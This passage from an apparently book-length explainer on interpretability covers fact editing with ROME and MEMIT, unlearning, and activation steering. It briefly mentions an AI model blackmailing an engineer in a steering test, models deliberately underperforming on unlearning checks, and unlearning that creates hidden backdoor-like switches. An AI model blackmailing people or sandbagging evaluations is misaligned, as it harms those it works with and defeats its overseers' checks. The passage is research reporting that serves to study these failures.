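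Méloux and colleagues point out that, instead of requiring a unique explanation, one could settle for explanations that predict behaviour and allow people to change it. This works for the swaps that researchers have already tried, because the rival programs agree on those. Suppose the shop wants a limit of $150. It could paste the value for "too large" into every conversation about a $170 refund, using any of the matching programs as a guide. But to make the model apply the new limit on its own, somebody has to change the weights that compare the amount with the limit. Two programs that put the comparison in different places imply different edits, and their perfect scores don't show which edit will work, just as knowing where a model stores a fact doesn't show where to edit it.

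### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

If so many explanations pass the tests, perhaps researchers should prefer the useful ones. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) calls intervention "a fundamental goal of interpretability" and proposes grading methods by how well they allow it. If a method identifies a feature as representing yoga, turning that feature up should make the model write coherently about yoga.

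Researchers tested whether interpretability methods could steer four small models toward ten simple topics, using 210 open-ended prompts. Probes identified the topics with 100% accuracy but were poor at steering, apparently because they had learned accidental patterns in the training sentences. Wrong labels made sparse autoencoders less effective. For example, a feature labeled "references to coffee" sometimes stood for beans. The best interpretability methods, which translate the residual stream directly into words, got the topic into roughly 50–60% of outputs before the text became noticeably less coherent. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods.

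The test is good at exposing bad labels, but it doesn't reliably measure understanding, because prompting scores highest even though it explains nothing about the model's insides.

*WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation in terms of control. An explanation of a model's next word is a minimal set of neurons that, when held at fixed values, keeps that word the same even if the prompt changes. On a task of judging the tone of sentences, holding one or two neurons fixed in Gemma-2-2B preserved the answer for 92% of altered prompts, while holding the three neurons with the largest measured contributions preserved it for only 46%.

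Yu and colleagues hold each neuron at 6.5 times the highest activation they had recorded for it on those prompts. Their results show that these neurons can control the answer when forced far outside their usual range, but don't establish that the same neurons explain the model's normal answers.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a broader standard. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads someone to make a decision outside interpretability that they wouldn't otherwise have made. They judge the work by how precisely the researchers describe the action and how well they have tested whether it helps. A method for changing a model should beat prompting and fine-tuning, work in more than one setting, and leave unrelated abilities alone.

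Besides control, this standard gives credit for helping people decide when to distrust a model's answer or how to design the next model. Orgad and colleagues say that the discovery of induction heads, a mechanism that lets language models continue patterns from earlier in a text, directly influenced the design of a later architecture, Mamba. The theory of tides would also meet the standard, because tide tables help harbour masters make better decisions even though nobody can control the tides.

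Judging interpretability research by its practical use would still miss some things. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defends work that starts from curiosity because nobody yet knows which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't ask every project to be useful immediately. Discouraging results are also easy to undervalue. A researcher who showed that the shop's refund rule consists of forty overlapping mechanisms would have no practical tool to offer, but would have explained why every attempt to edit the rule cleanly had failed.

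The standard can also fail in the other direction, when an intervention works for a reason unrelated to the explanation, as zeroing Yavuz's 12 neurons did. If the goal had only been to weaken the model's answers about capitals, nobody would have had a reason to look further.

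## Can a single fact or skill be edited or removed?

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must get the answer from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Facts like this are good for testing whether a model can be edited by hand, because they are short, anyone can check them, and a researcher can say in advance what a clean edit would look like.

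In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to edit single facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. They looked for the place where the model retrieves a fact, then overwrote the fact there. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), is old for the field, but it is the simplest to follow in full, and researchers still test it.

### Tracing a fact

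To locate a fact, the researchers ran the same prompt three times, a procedure they call causal tracing.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers record the residual stream at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the tokens that make up "Space Needle". The model has lost track of the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
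3. In the restored run, they add the same noise, but at one token and one layer they paste in the vector from the clean run and let the model carry on from there.

The effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the noise cuts the probability from 0.92 to almost zero and restoring one clean vector raises it to 0.40, that vector carried much of the information the model uses to predict "Seattle".

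Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this recovery came from the banks of neurons. Restoring only a neuron bank's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues inferred that when the model reaches the end of a name, neurons in the middle layers retrieve what it has learned about the subject, and attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

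### Rewriting one matrix

A bank of neurons ends with a matrix *W*, whose columns are the neurons' writing vectors. ROME treats this matrix as a lookup table. The key *k* is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value *Wk* is the vector the bank adds to the residual stream.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers need a key *k*₀ for the Space Needle and a value *v*₀ that makes the model answer "Paris". For the key, they average the activations over 50 short random openings, each followed by the name. For the value, they use gradient descent to search for a vector that would produce "Paris" if the neuron bank wrote it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". This search leaves the weights alone. The edit itself then takes one step:

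*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*₀)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*₀ − *Wk*₀) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*₀) · *k*₀)

The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys are common. Of all the matrices that turn *k*₀ into exactly *v*₀, the edited matrix changes the outputs for common keys least, measured by total squared error. The change has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Each neuron's writing vector moves along the same direction, Λ, but by a different amount. In GPT-2 XL, the edit changes about ten million weights.

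A tiny case shows what can go wrong. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, *W* simply returns whatever it receives, and all inputs count equally, so that *C* drops out of the formula. We want the key (1, 0) to give (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the matrix changes like this:

```
before:  1  0        after:  0  0
         0  1                1  1
```

The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as intended, and the key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to give (0.6, 0.8), now gives (0, 1.4). It overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so it gets 0.6 of the change. If the edited key belongs to the Space Needle, the overlapping one might belong to another tower in Seattle.

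A cleverer formula wouldn't help. The third key is 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second, so any matrix that gives the right outputs for those two must give (0, 1.4) for the third. *C* only affects how the damage is spread across the keys. If the overlapping key turned up nine times as often as each of the others, the formula would give it about (0.51, 0.89), which is close to its old value, but (0, 1) would now give (0.64, 0.36). Real layers have far more room because they have thousands of neurons, but they also have to handle far more than three keys.

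### How good the edits were

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 false statements. Each comes with rewordings and with prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer is still correct. The table gives some results for GPT-2 XL, in per cent.

| Method | New answer beats the old one | Same, in rewordings | Old answer still wins for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
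| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either changed facts about similar subjects too or failed when the prompt was reworded, and ROME mostly avoided both problems. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model generated text in which he worked with the physician Joseph Lister. Its text wrongly described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer both before and after the edit.

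The scores are lenient, though, because an edit counts as successful if "Paris" becomes more likely than "Seattle", even if the model would actually write some third word. The edited model also credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine, which was not part of the edit. Meng and colleagues warn that a model will fill in plausible new facts around an edit, and that these are likely to be false. They also found that an edit works in only one direction. Editing "The Space Needle is in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a second edit.

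### Does it help to know where the fact is?

ROME seemed to show that understanding a model helps control it, since tracing pointed to the middle layers and edits there worked best. But both findings were averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it.

They used GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, edited the fact at each of those layers with ROME, and scored each edit by

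(*p*′ − *p*) / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of the new, false answer before the edit and *p*′ is its probability afterwards. An edit that lifts the false answer from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90.

At layer 6, where people usually apply ROME to this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits succeeded at layers 4–9.

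Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME averaged more than 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little left to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects how poorly ROME works at the last layer. Hase and colleagues' further experiments partly address this concern. They tried other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and other editing methods, including fine-tuning. Across these, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial task in which the edited model has to give the right answer despite the same noise that tracing uses. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

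Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what the rest of the model contributes. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large contribution towards "Paris" from one layer can outweigh smaller ones towards "Seattle" from several others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this somewhat puzzling, since swapping a model's layers around usually damages it badly. They also think the best place to edit a fact needn't be where tracing finds information about it passing through the model.

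The experiments covered short English prompts, whole layers and models of at most 6 billion weights, so finer methods might do better. Tracing gave a rough picture of how the model recalls facts, which helped to design an editor. In particular, it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, and edits aimed at that token work better on average than edits aimed elsewhere. But knowing where tracing found a particular fact barely helped to edit that fact.

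People who use ROME sometimes skip the tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing methods can change a model's moral judgements, applied ROME at a software library's default layer. Its main experiments still used GPT-2 XL.

### What follows from a fact

If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France, visitors would pay for tickets in euros, and nobody could walk there from Pike Place Market. A well-written program stores the city in one variable that every other part reads, so changing that variable is enough to produce all these consequences. But a model may have learned "the Space Needle is in Washington State" separately, in which case editing the city leaves the state unchanged.

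Tests with rewordings don't reveal this, because a reworded question has the same answer. *Interpretable and Controllable Language Models*, a talk by Hase, summarised earlier experiments with a small model in which the consequences of an edit were harder to get right than its rewordings. The edits also did more harm to closely related facts than to random ones. Correcting a model's mistake was harder than putting in a new one, which is a problem because CounterFact only tests putting mistakes in, whereas a shop would want to correct them.

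The consequences of an edit are hard to test at scale, since somebody has to work out what follows from each fact. MEMIT, ROME's successor from the same group, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. According to Hase, GPT-J still got about 90% of rewordings right after 10,000 MEMIT edits and kept about 75% of the facts about similar subjects. MEMIT's evaluation did not test consequences.

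### Edits on top of edits

MEMIT can make its 10,000 edits in one batch. But the people who run a model would more often find and fix errors one at a time, so each new edit would start from weights that earlier edits had changed.

The small matrix shows why this is harder. After the first edit, the key (0.6, 0.8) gave (0, 1.4) by mistake. Suppose somebody notices and uses the same formula to set it back to (0.6, 0.8). The matrix becomes

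```
0.36  0.48
0.64  0.52
```

and the third key is correct again. But (1, 0) now gives (0.36, 0.64), so the repair has undone part of the first edit. And (0, 1), which nobody had touched, gives (0.48, 0.52) instead of (0, 1). A further edit could repair either of these and would disturb something else.

With enough dimensions, each edit disturbs the model's other facts only slightly, but the damage adds up. If each edit spoiled one in 10,000 of the other facts at random, 10,000 edits would spoil about 63% of them.

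### Where editing stands

Editing methods have done much worse in tests closer to ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited models on standard question-answering data and then let them write their answers unaided. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with the more than 96% reported in earlier work. The main reason was that earlier tests supplied the correct beginning of the answer before asking for each next token, so an early mistake couldn't affect later tokens, and the model never had to end the answer itself. When the researchers made edits one after another, the methods failed badly after only 1,000 edits.

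*Believe It or Not*, a paper by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program and elsewhere, tests how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. A deep belief should influence answers several steps removed from the fact, survive being challenged, and resemble genuine knowledge when measured with a probe. Neither editing the weights directly nor stating the fact in the prompt produced such beliefs. Training the model on many artificial documents that take the fact for granted often did, but beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile.

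This is a bad result for control from the inside, because the more successful method doesn't require knowing where the fact is or how the model recalls it. It probably works because it is less targeted. Documents about a Space Needle in Paris would mention the euro, the Métro and the view of the Seine, so training on them would adjust many associations that ROME leaves alone.

Editing methods can change a model's answer to a particular question, often without spoiling its answers to neighbouring ones. They are much worse at keeping the rest of the model consistent with the change, and at continuing to work through a year of routine corrections. Someone with a long list of facts that keep changing would do better to keep the list in a database and have ordinary software copy the relevant entries into the prompt.

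### Deleting and hiding

Developers sometimes want to remove a fact or skill from a model without replacing it. Researchers call this unlearning. The usual examples are private data and dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers. Most methods train the model further so that it does badly on the unwanted subject but as well as before on everything else.

Suppose the shop's assistant has memorised a former supplier's confidential price list from old conversations. The shop applies an unlearning method and asks for a few prices, and the assistant no longer gives them. Either the prices are gone from the weights, or they are still there and the assistant has learned not to reveal them. As in ordinary training, the two cases can't be distinguished by a score that depends only on outputs, because the replies are the same. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026)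 argues that existing methods treat forgetting as a change in behaviour, so what looks like forgetting is often suppression.

A reliable block may be enough if customers can reach the assistant only through the shop's website. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, so a block offers much less protection than deletion would.

Retraining can tell the two cases apart. Suppose the list has 200 prices that follow no pattern. After making the assistant unlearn all of them, the shop retrains it on 100 and asks for the other 100. An assistant that had lost the list could only guess, because the first 100 prices give no clue to the rest. If it gets most of them right, they must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

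*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* presents this kind of retraining test as stricter than the usual tests, which mostly check whether a probe or a clever prompt can find the information. A model could pass those tests and still reveal the information to a better prompt found later. The retraining test should also be fairly hard for a model to pass by deliberately underperforming.

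Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran such a test in 2024 on unlearning methods then in use. They report in their abstract that retraining a model on some of the unlearned facts brought its accuracy on the others back to 88% of its level before unlearning. A model that had first answered 60% of the questions correctly would have returned to about 53%. They also warn against testing methods by teaching a model new facts and then trying to remove them. Methods look more robust on such facts than on what a model learned in its original training, which is what developers want to remove.

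The retraining test gives stronger evidence when a method fails it than when one passes. If retraining doesn't bring the knowledge back, the knowledge may be gone, or the retraining may have been too short or of the wrong kind.

### Unlearned models in November 2026

Shone and Dunlap examined published models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity material. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

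According to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), some of the unlearned models scored close to 25% on the usual multiple-choice test, which is what guessing among four options would give. The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to the answers themselves. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions that the model had got right before unlearning.

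The other nine may not have forgotten. Some methods that generalise well seem to have created something like a backdoor, a hidden switch that spoils the model's answers when it is given text on the forbidden subject. Such a switch would also produce a low score. Shone and Dunlap say only that the methods "appear" to do this, and their evidence comes from one subject and from open models, but it agrees with the retraining results of two years earlier, which came from a quite different method. A week later, Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) described another controlled study in which standard tests suggested successful forgetting but changed questions suggested otherwise.

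An audit like this is a good use of interpretability. Looking inside the models gave developers a reason to distrust a reassuring score, and it didn't require understanding the models completely.

*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* offers an explanation for why unlearning so often hides a skill instead of removing it. Most unlearning methods hardly change the weights, and the structure behind the skill stays in place. The easiest way to lower the score during training is to disconnect that structure from the output. Taking it apart would mean reorganising much of the network, which the usual objective doesn't reward.

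### Why removal is hard

Another approach, which might work better, is to find the neurons behind an unwanted fact and switch them off. In other experiments, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons to remove each of 15 facts, out of 18 tested. Changing that many neurons is practical, but there are far too many for the edit to be like changing one line of code.

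When the researchers disabled the neurons that helped the model name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead, because the remaining neurons still pointed to a famous Latin American writer. An operator who removes a fact this way may get a confident wrong answer instead of the "I don't know" they hoped for.

A skill is harder to remove than a fact because it has no clear boundary. Someone who can defend a computer network knows a lot about attacking one, and both depend on general programming. Unrelated topics can also share neurons, so silencing the "John" neuron to remove knowledge of hacking tools also weakens an answer about the Bible. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that trained models aren't organised in a way that makes it easy to cut out one capability, and that current unlearning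 fails after a few steps of hostile retraining.

Removal holds up better when developers control what the model learns during training or train a new model afterward. They can leave dangerous documents out of the training data. The resulting model can withstand 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, though it can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in the prompt. Developers can also apply an unlearning method and then train a fresh model to imitate the result. The new model learns from the old one's outputs, so it is unlikely to pick up knowledge that the old one still has but doesn't express. This takes much more computation than an edit. A third approach, used in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), is to try to gather the knowledge during training into a part of the model that developers can remove later. Anthropic cautions, however, that some skills may be too entangled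 with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### Next to one line of code

The shop's programmer only had to change `REFUND_LIMIT` from 200 to 150 to lower the refund limit. If the shop used ROME to make the same change in its assistant, by editing how it completes "The shop's refund limit is", the assistant would probably say "$150" when a customer asks. But it might still approve a refund of $180, because the neurons used to complete a sentence about the limit may have nothing to do with the ones used to decide on a request. Meng and colleagues didn't investigate numerical or logical knowledge.

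Like a change to code, a ROME edit can be found by comparing the old and new versions. Subtracting the old weights from the new shows that a single matrix has changed, and that the change has rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the patterns ROME leaves in the weights to identify the edited layer, and even the kind of relation edited, such as where a thing is located. An engineer can use this rudimentary diff to learn that a landmark's location was changed, but not whether the model still gives the ticket price in the old currency.

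A programmer who deletes a function can search the code to confirm that it is gone, but a developer who tries to remove a skill from a model by unlearning has no equivalent check. The developer can only try to bring the skill back, and if that fails, someone who tried harder might still succeed.

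## Can behaviour be adjusted while the model runs?

Unlike ROME, steering does not change the model's weights. Extra code adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, and switching that code off restores the model's original behaviour. A shop could steer its assistant only in conversations about refunds, and could adjust the strength for each customer.

### Finding a vector and adding it

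The vector usually comes from contrasting examples, by the same subtraction of averages used for persona vectors and the simplest probes. If the shop wants a stricter assistant, for example, it can take the model's average activations on strict replies and subtract the average on lenient ones.

1. It collects 100 replies in which staff held firm about a refund and 100 in which they gave way, and runs them all through the model.
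2. At one layer, it records the residual stream at the last token of every reply and averages each group.
3. It subtracts the lenient average from the strict one and scales the result to length 1. This is the steering vector, *v*.
4. In a new conversation, the model runs normally up to the same layer. There the code replaces the stream *h* at each token with *h*′, and the later layers carry on from that:

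*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) follows this recipe almost exactly. The researchers steered at layer 40, which left half the network to act on the change. They made the model always pick its most likely next token, so any difference between two outputs had to come from α. They also ran the model with α = 0 as a control.

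Subtracting the averages removes what the two groups share but keeps any accidental differences between them. If the strict replies also happen to be shorter, *v* will partly represent brevity.

Other vectors are ready-made, such as the direction *d*ᵢ that a sparse autoencoder has for each feature and the writing vector *w* of each neuron. Researchers can also use gradient descent to find a vector that makes the desired replies more likely. This often works better, but it reveals nothing about what the vector stands for, so it has much in common with ordinary training.

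### Where side effects come from

If a stream has only two numbers, *h* = (2, 1), adding the steering vector *v* = (0, 1) with strength α = 3 changes it to (2, 4). The reading for a behaviour that depends only on the second number rises from 1 to 4, as intended. But an unrelated behaviour might depend on both numbers, with reading weights *r* = (0.5, 0.5). Steering unintentionally doubles its reading, from 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

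In this simple picture, steering changes a behaviour's reading by α(*r* · *v*), which is zero only if *r* and *v* are at right angles. Someone who knew *r* could avoid changing the unrelated reading by pushing along (−1, 1) instead. With α = 3, the stream becomes (−1, 4), the intended reading is still 4, and the unrelated one stays at 1.5. But the first number falls from 2 to −1, which would disturb any third behaviour that uses it. A real stream has thousands of numbers, so there are far more directions that could avoid such side effects, but nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours, let alone their reading weights.

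The size of the push also matters. If the unrelated behaviour starts only when its reading passes 2, any α up to 1 won't trigger it. Most models also rescale the stream before each layer uses it, so a very large push shrinks everything else in the layer's input. The example leaves out this rescaling.

The side effects of steering are often asymmetric. They would be symmetric if people steered each behaviour with the same vector the model used to read it, because *a* · *b* equals *b* · *a*. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) reports measurements of how 67 behaviours affect one another in three open models. Side effects were widespread, and steering towards behaviour A could strengthen B while steering towards B weakened A. The researchers could still forecast, before any steering, which behaviours a vector would affect most and whether it would strengthen or weaken them.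 This is very useful to engineers, though a forecast covers only the behaviours that somebody thought to include.

Increasing α can change which task a vector steers a model towards, although the formula suggests it would only strengthen the same effect. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) built a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they show that such effects are possible but not how common they are. He sees no reason to call them less natural than differences of averages. Testing a vector at one strength doesn't establish what it will do at twice that strength.

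### From the Golden Gate Bridge to social bias

Steering first reached a wide public in May 2024, when Anthropic put online for 24 hours a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic's post *Golden Gate Claude* calls the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That is a fair description of the change itself, but it altered the model's replies on almost every subject.

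Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering the same model with each of 29 features that seemed related to social bias or political views. The strengths ranged from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model did about as well as usual on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Outside that range its accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The usable range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

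Within that range, many features did what their labels suggested. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration raised it by only 3.9%. A feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. The labels were based on the texts that activate each feature, and those texts don't necessarily show how the feature changes an answer, or even in which direction.

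The best result came from a feature for multiple perspectives and balance. At a strength of 5, it lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing the model's accuracy on the bias test. A similar feature for neutrality reduced bias in all nine categories but may have slightly lowered accuracy.

The study covered 29 features out of millions and relied on multiple-choice questions. The researchers steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, so some of the odd effects may come from a distorted reading of the question. In a small side experiment, they tried to shift the same political answers by changing the prompt and got a similar mix of intended and unintended effects.

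### Steering against a plain request

If a prompt does as well, there is little reason to go inside. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, made this comparison on a large scale. Its 500 concepts came from the labels of SAE features. Each method had to make Gemma 2, in its 2-billion and 9-billion-weight versions, bring a concept into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (*C*), for addressing the request (*I*) and for fluency (*F*), and the total was

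3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*), or zero if any of the three was zero.

An answer that is fluent and fully expresses the concept, but only partly addresses the request, scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. A fluent answer about the bridge that ignores the request scores 0.

On AxBench, prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE features did far worse. Later work has narrowed the gap. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled examples to choose and name the SAE features, which then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights. Part of the poor result therefore came from steering with the wrong features. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to repeat the Golden Gate demonstration on an open model, also got better results from SAE features than AxBench suggested, but a direct instruction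 still worked better. Turning up several Eiffel Tower features at once was hardly better than turning up one well-chosen feature.

A prompt also works by changing activations, so in *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte examined the changes that successful prompts make and trained a simple steering method to imitate them. They found that a prompt changes activations more at some tokens than at others, whereas most steering methods apply the same strength at every token. Their method, which varies the strength by token, compared well with prompting on AxBench, but prompting did better on IFEval, a test with more complex instructions.

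AxBench's scores leave out most side effects. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. Heyman and Vandeputte's method still beat prompting on AxBench's score. But no steering method put more of the concept into the answers than prompting did without also doing more damage, on average, across eleven measures of side effects. Stronger steering generally produced more of the concept and more damage.

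The table gives some results for the smaller model, with each adjustable method at its best strength. The changes are relative to the unsteered model, on scales from 0 to 2. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Loss of fluency, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tailored to the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
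| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's method, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Vector from gradient descent | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The task itself causes some loss of relevance, since the concept often has nothing to do with the request, but the prompt loses much less than the other methods. In the last two columns, the difference of averages puts about as much of the concept into the other languages as into English, but damages the answers there more than twice as much. A shop that tuned its vector on English conversations could easily miss how much worse it makes the answers to a customer who writes in Portuguese.

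Side effects are sometimes helpful. Some weak pushes improved scores on unrelated tests, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the gain. This fits the two-number example, where the sign of *r* · *v* determines which way the unrelated behaviour moves.

Both Gemma models date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and weighting the eleven measures differently would change the averages. Still, anyone who can write a prompt should probably try that first to get a model to bring up a topic. Unlike a prompt, steering can be adjusted continuously, and some methods, when applied strongly enough, make the model express the concept more fully than the prompt does.

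### Choosing the vector

Since a feature's label comes from the texts that activate it, two features can have similar labels but quite different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in a May 2026 post from Anthropic's interpretability team, describe two features that both activate when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to text about green and directly favour words for green, but suppressing one changes the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other has no effect.

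The two features have different effects because they feed different later features. The one that seemed to do nothing connects mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use. The other connects to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The researchers therefore asked for the hex value of green while suppressing the apparently useless feature, and the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

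To see whether this works more widely, they put together ten groups of three to five lookalike features, in each of which only one could change the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the score for each ranking was

(rank given to the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1),

so 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average. With only the texts that activate each feature, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature directly favours brought this to 0.446. With the later connections as well, it reached 0.355. In a group of four, that puts the right feature at about second place on average, where guessing would put it midway between second and third. The researchers call the problem "far from solved", and ten groups is a small sample.

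They also used the method on the blackmail test with Claude Haiku 4.5. Several features seemed to be about desperation. Most of them fed into features for discussing desperation, but one fed into features for acting on it. Only turning up that one made the model blackmail the engineer.

Steering with neurons takes less work because researchers can inspect the neurons' writing vectors directly. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open models by looking at both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Steering with these neurons' writing vectors worked about as well as methods that need training. A researcher doesn't have to build a sparse autoencoder or collect labelled examples, and can use an AI agent or even a simple similarity search to pick the neurons. This kind of steering may still not work as well as a good prompt. Like the work on connections, the result supports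 judging a part of a model by its effect on the rest. So does the gambling experiment with Gemma, in which a readable direction failed to change the wagers.

### Letting the input set the strength

A fixed α applies the same steering when a customer asks about delivery times as when one invents a story about a manager. One remedy is to steer only when a detector finds that the activations need correcting, but then the steering depends on the detector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that corrects tokens in Llama-3.3-70B when they fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. Many neutral tokens also fell on that side, so the method altered harmless text and the model's MMLU score dropped sharply. Another method in the paper kept the score within about 3 points of the unsteered model's.

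A neuron already works this way, because its activation decides how much of its writing vector it adds. The same arithmetic connects steering to weight editing. Let *k* be the list of neuron activations in a bank, *W* the matrix of their writing vectors, and *s* a list of weights that decides when to push. Then

(*W* + *vs*ᵀ)*k* = *Wk* + (*s* · *k*)*v*.

The left side is a rank-one edit to the weights. The right side is the original output plus *v* scaled by *s* · *k*, which depends on the input. A ROME edit therefore amounts to steering stored in the weights, with *s* chosen so that the steering is strongest for one subject, such as the Space Needle.

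This helps to explain a widely shared demonstration from autumn 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra greatly improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by rewriting some of its weights without training it. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, the post that announced the result, presented it as a sign that AI systems will soon program other networks' weights directly. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is equivalent to steering with a strength that depends on the input. The small model tended to get stuck repeating itself, which Astra's prompt had mentioned as a possible problem. After confirming this from the model's answers, Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, computed a direction from them, and changed the weight matrices to steer the model away from repetition.

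Wang and colleagues improved the result further by training *s*. They wrote their post to weaken the larger claim, and it does. But another AI had found a fault, identified a direction for it and fixed it from inside the model, which made the model much more useful. Looping is unusually easy to fix this way because it is simple to recognise and never wanted.

### Recovering in the middle of an answer

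Customers can't see a steering vector, so they can't argue with it as they can with an instruction in the prompt, but the rest of the model can still counteract it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to explain things like how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated SAE feature at every token they wrote. In one case, steered with a feature for human body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The steering was still active, and the new answer included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

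Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of about 4,900 steered attempts, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 attempts. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it misses any recovery without one. It also depends on the steering strength, because weak steering causes few problems and strong steering produces gibberish.

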